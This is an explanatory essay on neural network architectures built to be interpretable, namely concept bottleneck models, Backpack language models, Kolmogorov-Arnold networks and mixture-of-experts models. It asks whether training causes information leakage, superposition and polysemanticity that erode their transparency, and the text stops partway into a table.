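# Neural networks built to be interpretable, and whether training erodes their transparency

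## What a transparent architecture promises and how that promise can fail

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, using a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers using examples, and the finished network comes with no explanation of why they work. Some interpretability researchers look for an explanation after the network is finished. Others change the network itself to make it transparent by design, meaning that people can read its inner parts directly without a separate explanation method.

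In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued for readable models because an explanation fitted afterwards can never be wholly faithful. An explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere would be the same model. If an explanation is right about 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and its user cannot tell which are which. The readable models Rudin gave as examples were often small. One was a list of three rules that predicts re-arrest from age and past crimes as accurately as a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. A person can check every line of such a list. Neural networks built to be interpretable are harder to check, because the readable part sits on top of a large trained network that nobody can read. The user has to trust that the label on the readable part describes the information it receives from that network.

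Researchers have tried to build transparency into neural networks with four kinds of architecture. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of human-named properties of the input and then predicts the answer from that list. A Backpack language model gives every word several "sense" vectors and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network puts a learned function of one variable on each connection, which people can plot and sometimes write as a formula. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of the input to a few of its many subnetworks, in the hope that each will specialise in something recognisable.

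### A small classifier

A network that sorts photographs of birds into species receives each photograph as a list of pixel values. Each unit (also called a neuron) in the next layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Further layers do the same to the numbers they receive, and the last one produces a probability for each species. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its representation of the photograph. In a layer of three units, the representation is a point in three-dimensional space.

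A feature is a property of the input whose value the representation carries. It might be the redness of the wing, or something nobody has a word for. A feature is often a direction, so that the redder the wing, the further the representation moves that way, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists many counterexamples. Below, a concept means a property with a human name, such as "has a red wing", that people want a part of the network to stand for.

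The training loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right species, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts every weight many thousands of times, each time in the direction that lowers the average loss. It doesn't directly push the network towards a desirable property unless some term in the loss measures that property.

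Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, added such a term. One layer of their bird classifier had 112 units, one for each annotated attribute of the bird, and a concept loss penalised differences between each unit's output and its annotation. Another model predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, from knee x-rays and used them to grade arthritis.

### Polysemantic, superposed, entangled

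A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Researchers keep finding polysemantic units in ordinary networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out one possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which is that the network represents more features than it has units.

Superposition means storing more features in a representation than it has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three features in two units, their directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose only one feature is present, with strength 1. Reading along its own direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −1/2. The −1/2 is interference,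 and a ReLU sets it to zero, so all three feature values are recovered exactly from two numbers. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the layer outputs (0, 0), which no decoder can distinguish from the output when none of the three is present. Superposition therefore works as long as features rarely occur together.

Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though people often treat them as the same thing. Suppose one unit represents red wings and another represents long beaks, and we rotate both features' directions by 45 degrees. A red wing now raises both units by 0.71, while a long beak raises one by 0.71 and lowers the other by the same amount. Both units have become polysemantic, but the two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating the axes back recovers the original features. No change of axes could give three features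 in two units a unit each. Polysemantic units can also appear in networks with enough units for every feature. Shi and colleagues describe such models, in which random starting weights still put several features on the same unit. A polysemantic unit therefore isn't enough to show superposition. How much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition remains an open question. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that there is ample evidence for superposition, while Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

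A representation is entangled if changing the part that encodes one feature also changes other features. Suppose unit P encodes the sum of wing redness and beak length, and unit Q encodes beak length alone. Q is perfectly monosemantic, but wing redness can only be read by subtracting Q from P. Someone who raises Q by 1 to change only beak length therefore also lowers the wing redness reading by 1.

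### Mutual information, probes and interventions

Toss two fair coins. Seeing one land gives no clue about the other, and their mutual information is 0 bits. Glue them together so that they always land alike, and seeing one settles the other: 1 bit. If they agree nine times in ten, the figure is 0.53 bits. In general

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. For the glued coins there are two possible pairs, each with probability 1/2 where independent coins would give 1/4, so each contributes 1/2 × log₂ 2 and the total is 1. The numbers inside a trained network are continuous and often come in long vectors, so there researchers can only estimate mutual information.

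A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a feature from a representation. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a synthetic task in which models sort pictures of robots. Foot shape mattered for the answer, but the concept list covered only six of the ten types of foot. A probe trained on robots with the missing types recovered their foot shape from one model's concept vectors with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on the familiar robots were between 30% and 90% accurate on the same task. The model had encoded the missing property in a form that its final layer, which had seen only familiar robots, could hardly use.

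A linear probe's failure is no more conclusive than its success, because the probe can miss information that is present. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single number, with one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. A linear probe never explains more than half of either feature's variance, while a decoder with a ReLU comes close to explaining all of it as the features become rare.

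An intervention goes further than a probe because someone sets an internal part to a chosen value and observes how the output changes. Koh and colleagues imagined a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, sets that concept to "absent", and gets a corrected grade.

### Three promises

Someone who calls an architecture transparent may be promising any of three things:

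1. Accuracy: each part predicts the property on its label.
2. Purity: each part carries that property and nothing else about the input.
3. Exclusivity: the output depends on the labelled parts and on nothing else.

The concept loss trains effectively for accuracy. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues got about 3% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network. The architecture ensures exclusivity, since the final layer receives only the concept units, but nothing enforces purity. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a part could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss, as long as its concept can be recovered from it. Accuracy requires high mutual information I(Z;C) between a part Z and its concept C, whereas purity requires I(Z;X|C) = 0, meaning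 that the part adds no information about the input X for anyone who already knows the true concept.

Hardly any network with soft concepts (values passed on as continuous numbers) would meet a standard that strict. A wing-colour unit that outputs 0.6 for a blurred photograph and 0.99 for a sharp one also carries information about sharpness. Information beyond the label is called leakage, and researchers therefore concentrate on leakage that bears on the answer or on other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In concepts-task leakage, a predicted concept Ĉ carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does, so that I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). In interconcept leakage, two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true concepts do.

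An invented example shows how a concept unit can stay accurate while losing purity. Two equally common species, A and B, both have red wings and differ only in the beak, which is not on the concept list. After training, the "red wing" unit gives 0.98 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.03 for every other bird. Rounding those values gives the correct label every time. Yet among red-winged birds, the true concept carries 0 bits of information about the species, while the unit's value carries 1 bit, so the unit is no longer pure. The training loss favored this result. Lowering the value for B from 0.98 to 0.90 adds about 0.09 to the concept loss on photographs of B, but telling the two species apart reduces the species loss on photographs of both by up to 0.69, the loss from guessing between them at random.

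Exclusivity still formally holds here, because the answer depends only on the labelled unit, even though that unit also carries information about the beak. A residual path breaks exclusivity by letting unlabelled information reach the output alongside the concepts. If the path is one unlabelled unit that responds to the reeds where species A nests, the final layer can put nearly all its weight on that unit. The labels are as accurate as before, but a birdwatcher who switches "red wing" to "absent" sees no change in the answer. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe the extreme case, where a single unlabelled neuron holds the answer itself. Every weight in the final layer can still be inspected, but the concepts play no part in the prediction.

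Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If training hides information about spread in the "grade" unit, a doctor who corrects the grade also overwrites that information, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

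### The question, and what would answer it

Does the pressure to lower the training loss break purity or exclusivity? Where it does, do the labelled parts become polysemantic and entangled, with features in superposition, like the units of an ordinary network?

Both questions change somewhat from one architecture to another. Barez and colleagues separate semantic constraints, where people fix the concepts in advance, from structural ones such as sparsity or modularity, where people look afterwards at what the network has found. Of the four kinds, only the concept bottleneck model has labels before training. In the others, somebody names a sense vector, a curve or an expert after training, so even the name's accuracy has to be checked.

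The plainest evidence for a yes is a model that does better than its concepts allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor working from the true concepts. On the red-winged birds above, before the residual path goes in, that predictor scores 50% and the leaky network 100%. (With a residual path the comparison loses its force, since the model may exceed the limit legitimately.)

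Another test is to round each soft concept to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Rounding does not change whether a concept is classed as present or absent, so a large drop in accuracy means that the final layer was relying on the decimals. Skirzyński and colleagues found such a drop in models whose concepts came from an automated pipeline. A small drop is harder to interpret, because rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concept. To test exclusivity, Debot and Marra replace the contents of the unlabelled route with a value that does not depend on the input, and count how many predictions stay the same. If few do, exclusivity has failed.

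The opposite results would suggest that training does not erode transparency: rounding does not reduce accuracy, removing the unlabelled route does not change the answers, and correcting a concept changes the output as an expert would expect. Further support would come from networks that are trained from different random starts on data with a known structure and consistently learn that structure. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because a linear probe can miss information that is present.

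None of these results would by itself show that training pressure is the cause. Showing that requires comparing copies of one architecture trained with different weights on the concept loss relative to the task loss. Parisini and colleagues did this on a toy task with two concepts, where the answer was "yes" if either was present. When the concept loss had a low weight, the values of one concept's unit followed the answer more closely than they followed the concept.

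Leakage also need not make a model useless to its users. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that nobody can test whether leakage makes a model uninterpretable without first defining interpretability. The paper proposes measuring whether the answers are right, whether the concepts are right, and whether answers improve as people correct concepts. If the concept set lacks something the answer depends on, a model may need some leakage to be usable. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts this for leakage of information about the task but argues that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

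The claim that a network built to be interpretable resembles an ordinary one is stronger than the claim that its concept units leak. Testing the stronger claim requires applying the same probes and interventions to an ordinary network trained on the same data. According to Almudévar and colleagues, a unit in an ordinary network may hold only part of a concept, mixed with other information. A leaky concept unit still holds all of its own concept along with other information, so it can be much easier to interpret.

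## How the four kinds of architecture are built to be readable

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of readability. A model can have either without the other, and the four architectures combine them in different ways. A prediction has a readable representation if it depends only on quantities that mean something to people. It has a readable function if a person can follow the calculation, as with a weighted sum, a logic rule or a small decision tree.

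### Concept bottleneck models

To build a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network and resize one of its layers so that it has k units, one for each concept. Everything up to and including that layer is the encoder g, which turns the input x into a list of k predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). Everything after it is the head f, which turns the list into the answer:

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

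People have to annotate the training examples with concepts c as well as answers y, but the finished model predicts the concepts itself. (The idea of predicting attributes first is older. Researchers were using it to recognise faces and animals in 2009, before ordinary neural networks overtook those systems in accuracy.)

The network must compute its answer from the concepts in the bottleneck. If it instead predicts the concepts and the answer side by side from a shared layer, changing a concept has no effect on the answer. Even with the bottleneck in place, changing a concept shows only how the model responds, and the same change in a patient's knee may not have the same effect. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might be good evidence of arthritis without causing it. A model can then rely on its swelling unit even though reducing the swelling would not change the disease.

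The function f is readable only if it is simple. For birds, f was a single linear layer, so each species' score was a weighted sum of the 112 attributes, and anyone could look up the weights. For knee x-rays, f was a three-layer network, so a doctor could read the ten clinical findings but could not easily follow how they produced the grade.

The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", even if its wings were out of view in the photograph. In that case, the encoder can only predict the label correctly by using some other part of the picture.

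There are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts and, separately, fits f to the true concepts and the answers. The head first receives predicted concepts when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then freezes it and fits f to the concepts that g predicts.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of loss.

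The joint loss for one training example is

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where L_Y is the loss on the answer, L_C is the loss on a single concept and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ at zero, the model is an ordinary network with an oddly sized layer. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best answers while still predicting the concepts accurately, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. A weight of 0.01 is small. In the earlier example of two red-winged species, it would cut the cost of separating them through the "red wing" unit from 0.09 to 0.0009, against a saving of up to 0.69.

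Only joint training lets errors in the answer change the encoder. Sequential training keeps those errors from changing the encoder, but the head can still learn to use any pattern in the encoder's outputs, including patterns unrelated to the concepts' names.

### Hard concepts, soft concepts and logits

A concept unit first computes a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) turns a logit ℓ into a probability. The head can receive the logit, the probability (a soft concept), or the probability rounded to 0 or 1 (a hard concept).

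The choice between logits and probabilities makes a large difference to a linear head. A logit of 6 is twice as large as a logit of 3, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.998 and 0.95, are nearly the same. Koh and colleagues passed logits to the head in their sequentially and jointly trained classification models. They trained the independent model's head on true concepts, which are all 0 or 1.

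*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines a hard model as one whose head accepts only binary values after training. An independently trained soft model is trained in exactly the same way, with its head learning from zeros and ones, and differs only in that the head receives values like 0.7 in use. Hard concepts are difficult to train jointly because a tiny change in the encoder usually doesn't change a rounded value, which leaves the training procedure with no direction in which to adjust.

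How a model represents a concept also determines how a person intervenes on it. The general rule, as Espinosa Zarlenga states it, is to replace the concept's representation with one that corresponds to the desired probability. In a hard or soft model, a person marks a bone spur as present by entering 1. No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1, so in a logit model someone has to decide how large a number stands for "certainly present".

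Separate yes-or-no values don't capture how concepts go together, for instance that a bird with black wings probably has a black tail. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposes a model that predicts hard concepts one after another, each depending on the ones before it. The model also has a channel of additional hard values for information missing from the concept list. When a person corrects one concept, a sampling procedure updates the others accordingly. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes both this model and a later design by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, which avoids the slow one-by-one prediction by learning a single distribution over the concepts.

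### A vector for each concept

A concept list often lacks something that the answer depends on, and a single number per concept leaves little legitimate room for it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept a vector instead of a number. From the input, the network computes two vectors for concept i. One of them, ĉᵢ⁺, stands for the concept being present, and the other, ĉᵢ⁻, stands for its absence. A small scoring function reads both vectors and outputs a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in that proportion:

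ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

Suppose the "present" vector for red wings is (3, 1), the "absent" vector is (0, 2) and the predicted probability that the wings are red is 0.1. The mixture is 0.1 × (3, 1) + 0.9 × (0, 2) = (0.3, 1.9). The mixed vectors of all the concepts are joined end to end and passed to a linear head. If a birdwatcher can see that the wings are red and sets the probability to 1, the head receives (3, 1) for that concept instead.

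Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train the whole model jointly and simulate interventions during training. In a step they call RandInt, they replace predicted probabilities with the true concept values at random. When the true value is 1, the mixture contains only the "present" vector, so the loss on the answer adjusts that vector and not the "absent" one. They intend this to make each vector mean what its name implies and to make the model respond well when a person makes the same replacement later.

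Users receive the list of probabilities as the explanation, but the head works from the vectors. With 112 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers each, users would see 112 values while the head received 1,792. Both vectors also depend on the photograph, so two birds whose wings are certainly red can have quite different "red wing present" vectors. An intervention changes which vector the head receives, but not the numbers in either vector.

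### Unlabelled paths beside the concepts

A more direct way to supply missing information is to add units without labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) examines a hybrid design in which the bottleneck has k labelled units and a few unlabelled ones, and the head receives them all. The unlabelled units are meant to carry whatever information the concept list lacks, so that the labelled units can encode only their own concepts. Because the missing concepts have no annotations, the unlabelled units can learn only from the loss on the answer, so the model needs joint training.

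Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that is already trained. For each concept, they collect images with and without it (50 pairs in their experiments) and record the network's representation h(x) of each one. A linear classifier separates the two groups, and the direction vᵢ perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's direction. If nobody has annotated images, a model trained on both pictures and text can turn a written description such as "stripes" into a direction. The concept's score is the length of the representation along that direction, relative to the length of vᵢ:

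sᵢ(x) = ⟨h(x), vᵢ⟩ / ‖vᵢ‖².

A sparse linear head, in which most weights are zero or close to it, then predicts the answer from the scores. A user can read these weights and edit them for all future inputs. For example, a user who finds that the score for "dining table" counts towards the answer "wine glass" can set that weight to zero.

When the concepts are not enough, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second prediction r, which works directly from the network's representation:

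ŷ = f(s(x)) + r(h(x)).

The correction term r is trained only after the concept directions and the head are frozen, so it learns to correct the errors the concept part leaves. Anyone can later delete r and see what the concepts predict by themselves. The hybrid design doesn't guarantee this, because its labelled and unlabelled units learn together and can come to rely on each other.

Other designs try to label the missing information. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an incremental method by Shang and colleagues that first finds unlabelled directions and then tries to match them with further human concepts. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the Steerling-8B language model has a similar layout, and its hidden state is the sum of known concepts, discovered concepts and a residual.

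All models with an unlabelled path have the same basic form, which Debot and Marra write as

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(z|x) p(y|c,z),

where z is whatever travels along the path and the sum runs over all combinations of c and z. The z need not be a vector. In one design, called Concept Memory Reasoner, it is the number of a logic rule. The model has learned a set of such rules, and for each input it picks one and applies it to the concepts. A person can read the chosen rule, but the network that chose it is opaque.

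An unlabelled path can also make up for a head that is too simple. In an example from Debot and Marra, the answer is 1 when exactly one of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, is present. The concepts fully determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them gives it. If the path supplies z = c₁c₂, then y = c₁ + c₂ − 2z is exactly right. A linear head will therefore use the unlabelled path even though the concept set is complete. A neural network head could compute the answer without that path, so choosing the more readable function here makes the representation less readable.

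### Backpack language models

A language model reads a sequence of words or word pieces and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks whose layers repeatedly mix information between positions in the text. By the last layer, the representation of a word depends in a complicated way on everything before it. Suppose a model assigns a high probability to "he" after "The CEO believes that". This is probably an effect of the word "CEO", but a Transformer has no single place where someone could remove that effect for every sentence.

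Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, built a model that does have such places. Every word x in the vocabulary has k sense vectors, C(x)₁ to C(x)ₖ, which are the same in every sentence. Their models mostly used 16 per word. The representation at position i is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words up to that point:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(xⱼ)_ℓ.

The weight α_ℓij says how much sense ℓ of the word at position j counts towards the prediction at position i. No weight is negative, and for each sense number the weights across the words add up to 1. A linear map E then gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

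p(next word) = softmax(Eᵀoᵢ).

Because the map is linear, each sense vector contributes separately to the scores. For example, suppose that, before weighting, one invented sense of "science" adds 4 to the score of "fiction" and another adds 4 to the score of "experiment". After "She writes science", the weights might be 0.7 and 0.1, so the senses add 2.8 to "fiction" and 0.4 to "experiment". After a sentence about a laboratory, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.6, so they add 0.4 and 2.4. The context changes the size of each contribution but not which word's score it raises.

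To read a sense, Hewitt and colleagues multiply its vector by Eᵀ and list the words with the highest scores. Apart from the weight, these scores are exactly what the sense adds to any prediction, so nobody has to fit a separate explanation. They also propose using the vectors as controls. Setting the invented "fiction" sense to zero, for example, removes its contribution from every sentence at once. They warn that a sense is some aspect of how a word helps to predict other words, not a dictionary sense.

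The sense vectors come from a small network that all words share, rather than from a table, which would have to hold about 800,000 vectors for a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces. The network receives only the word itself, so its outputs can't depend on context, and anyone can compute them once after training and store them.

The weights come from an ordinary Transformer that reads the whole text so far. In the largest Backpack that Hewitt and colleagues trained, this Transformer had 124 million of the 170 million parameters. It does all the combining of words into meaning, because the sum can express relations between words only through the weights. If the text is a riddle, the Transformer may work out the solution and then put high weight on senses that happen to favour the right word. A reader of the sum would see which senses raised that word's score but learn very little about how the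 model solved the riddle.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In an ordinary network, each unit applies a fixed function, such as the ReLU, to the sum of its weighted inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, moved the functions to the connections and let training choose their shape. A unit in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network only adds up what arrives:

xⱼ(next layer) = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ).

Here φⱼᵢ is the learned function on the connection from unit i to unit j. Since it has one input and one output, people can plot it as a curve. The networks are named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from one-variable functions and addition. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as the inspiration for these networks and not their blueprint.

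Each curve is the sum of a spline and a fixed smooth function with an adjustable weight. A spline consists of short polynomial pieces, usually cubic, that join smoothly. It is computed as a weighted sum of small overlapping bumps, and training adjusts the height of each bump. Changing one height bends the curve only near that bump. More bumps allow finer detail, and a user can add them to a trained network without starting again. Noorizadegan and colleagues list many alternatives to splines, including waves and several kinds of polynomial. The choice affects how smooth the curves are and how easily people can interpret them.

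A freshly trained network has too many curves to read, so Liu and colleagues added a penalty for using them:

L = L_pred + λ(μ₁ Σ|Φ|₁ + μ₂ Σ S(Φ)).

The first term, L_pred, is the prediction loss. For each layer Φ, |Φ|₁ is the sum of its curves' average output sizes, so penalising it pushes unneeded curves towards zero. S(Φ) is an entropy that is high when many curves have similar sizes and low when a few dominate, so penalising it favours layers in which a small number of connections produce most of the output.

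Liu and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with an imagined user who has data generated by exp(sin(πx) + y²) but doesn't know the formula. The user starts with two inputs, five middle units and one output, connected by 15 curves. Training with the penalty leaves four of the five middle units nearly unused. A pruning step then deletes every unit whose largest incoming or largest outgoing curve has an average size below 0.01, and three curves remain. One looks like a sine, another like a parabola, and the last like an exponential.

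The user now replaces each spline with a named function f, such as the sine. A user who doesn't recognise a curve can get a list of candidates from the software. The learned curve may be a shifted or stretched version of f, so the software fits c·f(ax + b) + d to it by adjusting a, b, c and d. A final round of training adjusts only these numbers. If the loss then falls to the limit of the computer's precision, the user has found the right expression, and the program prints it as a formula with 3.14 in place of π.

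The formula is much easier to read than a table of weights, but the middle units still have no names. In the example, the one remaining middle unit computes sin(πx) + y², and whether that sum means anything depends on what x and y are. The plots help most when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as temperature or pressure. A birdwatcher would learn almost nothing from a curve for the brightness of a single pixel.

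Several sets of curves can also compute the same function. A product of two inputs has to go through sums, because units can only add. One way is to form x + y and x² + y² in the middle layer and use

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²).

Another is to form x + y and x − y and use

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

Both versions need two middle units and are exact, but their plots differ. Because the prediction loss is zero for both, only the penalty, the starting values and chance determine which one a user sees.

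### Mixture-of-experts models

Much of a Transformer's computation happens in blocks that process one word piece at a time. A mixture-of-experts model replaces such a block with M smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word piece. Engineers adopted this design to give models more parameters without a proportional increase in computation, not to make them interpretable.

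Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, set out the standard version. A component called the router multiplies the representation x of a word piece by a learned matrix W_g, which gives each expert a score. The model keeps the k highest scores, discards the rest, and turns the remaining ones into weights that add up to 1:

ω = softmax(TopK(W_g x)), ŷ = Σⱼ ωⱼ fⱼ(x).

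If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the model runs only the first two. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 f₁(x) + 0.27 f₂(x).

A user can therefore record exactly which experts processed each word piece and with what weight, but the experts have no labels describing what they do. The training loss rewards good predictions, and most models add a term that spreads the work evenly across experts. Nothing in the loss ties an expert to a subject or a grammatical role. An expert's number is also arbitrary, since swapping two experts along with their rows in W_g leaves the model's output unchanged. When a layer has only a few experts, each must handle a large share of the training text. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monet* that each expert must then cover many unrelated subjects.

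Their remedy is to have a great many experts, 262,144 in each layer. Storing each of them separately would take far too much memory. An earlier design that did so would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer for a million experts, even with a single hidden neuron in each. In one version of Monet, Park and colleagues assemble experts out of parts. A layer holds 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves, and any bottom half can combine with any top half:

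Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + b′ⱼ.

In this formula, U and V are weight matrices, b and b′ are constants, and σ is a simple function like the ReLU. With 512 choices each for i and j, there are 512² = 262,144 combinations. The router scores each expert's two halves separately and multiplies their weights to get the expert's weight.

Monet's training objective has two extra terms. A uniformity loss favours using all the halves about equally often. An ambiguity loss, based on 1 minus the largest routing weight, favours assigning each word piece to one choice with high confidence. Neither term requires the word pieces sent to an expert to have anything in common that a person would recognise. To check whether they do, Park and colleagues list the word pieces with the highest routing weights for an expert and name it by hand. They named one expert "chemical compounds" because its list came largely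 from formulas. The experts also share weights. Each bottom half belongs to 512 experts, so editing its weights changes all of them, although a user can still switch off a single combination through its routing weight.

Yang and colleagues interpret individual neurons inside the experts. They show that a mixture-of-experts layer is mathematically the same as one very wide ordinary layer. This wide layer contains the hidden neurons of all M experts, each multiplied by its expert's routing weight, so it has M × D neurons, where D is the number per expert. With eight experts of 1,000 neurons each and two experts active, the layer has 8,000 neurons, at least 6,000 of which are zero. They hypothesise that such wide, sparse layers have less need for superposition, because there are enough neurons for features to have their own and few neurons are active together.

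Ordinary routing achieves only part of this, since most neurons within a chosen expert can still be active at once. Yang and colleagues therefore made two changes in a model they call MoE-X. The first is to use the ReLU inside each expert, so that many neurons are exactly zero. The second is to route each word piece to the experts that would have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of the design, so they estimate the count. If the values that enter an expert's ReLUs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected number above zero is

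D · Φ(μ/s),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. An expert with 1,000 neurons and μ/s = 0 should have about 500 active neurons, and one with μ/s = −1 about 160, so the router would prefer the second. The model computes μ and s from the expert's own weights. When training raises an expert's routing weight, it therefore also adjusts that expert towards fewer active neurons.

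MoE-X thus directly encourages sparsity. Like the quantities in Monet's two extra terms, sparsity is a numerical property that the designers expect to go together with meaning. But a neuron that is active for only one token in a hundred can still be polysemantic.

### What the designs expose and leave open

| Design | What people can read | What the design leaves unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | A 0 or 1 for each named concept, and the head's weights if it is linear | Which evidence in the input the encoder uses for each concept |
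| Soft concepts and logits | A number for each named concept | What the exact number carries besides confidence in the concept |
| Concept embeddings | A probability for each named concept | The contents of the vectors that the head receives |
| Hybrid models with unlabelled units | The labelled values and, with a linear head, the weight on every unit | What the unlabelled units carry and how far the answer depends on them |
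| Post-hoc concepts with a residual | The concepts' share of the prediction, separate from the rest | Whether a concept's direction carries only that concept, and how large the residual's share is |
| Backpack | The words that each sense vector makes more or less likely | How the Transformer arrives at the weights, and whether a sense has one nameable meaning |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | A curve for each connection, and sometimes a formula | What the middle units mean, and which of several equivalent sets of curves training finds |
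| Ordinary mixture of experts | Which experts process each word piece, and with what weight | What an expert computes, and whether its word pieces have anything in common |
| Monet | The word pieces that each of 262,144 experts receives | Whether those word pieces share a nameable subject, and what the shared halves do |
| MoE-X | The few neurons that are active for each word piece | Whether an active neuron responds to one feature or several |

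## Theory: what training rewards and what the structure leaves open

The argument that training erodes transparency has four premises:

1. The training objective lets a labelled part carry information beyond its label.
2. When the concept list lacks something the answer depends on, carrying that information lowers the loss.
3. The concept layer has room for the extra information, and the head can read it.
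4. A network with more useful features than dimensions stores them in overlapping directions.

If all four premises hold, the labelled parts should come to encode other features as well, until they look much like the units of an ordinary network. Each premise holds only under certain conditions, some of which a designer controls.

### Sufficient but not minimal

A representation is sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information the input contains about that concept. It is minimal if it keeps no other information, as purity requires. Almudévar and colleagues show that training on the concept loss amounts to maximising I(Z;C), the information that a part Z carries about its concept C. This pushes Z towards sufficiency but not towards minimality.

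Z is minimal only if all red-winged birds produce the same distribution of values, however different their photographs. The ordinary concept training loss has no term that encourages this, so Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty.

A unit that isn't minimal is also harder to intervene on. To set it to "red", someone has to know which value means "red", and there may be no single such value. According to Almudévar and colleagues, the usual workaround is to set the unit to the 95th percentile of its observed values for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

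This shows only that the objective permits leakage. If the species doesn't depend on the colour of the sky, training doesn't reward the network for keeping that information. But the same paper cites earlier findings that networks often keep information irrelevant to their task, so a part can lose its purity even without such a reward.

### A missing concept

Suppose half of all birds have red wings, half have long beaks, and the two properties are independent. A bird belongs to species A exactly when it has both. If c stands for red wings and u for a long beak, the answer is y = c AND u. Only c is on the concept list.

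Before anyone looks at the bird, the answer is "yes" with probability 1/4, so the uncertainty is 0.81 bits. A hard concept reveals only c. If the wings aren't red, the answer is certainly "no". If they are red, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Each case has probability 1/2, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits and I(C;Y) = 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits. No head that receives only c can bring the task loss below 0.5 bits or the accuracy above 75%.

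A soft concept unit can do better by using four values:

| Red wing (c) | Long beak (u) | Species A (y) | Value of the "red wing" unit | Concept loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
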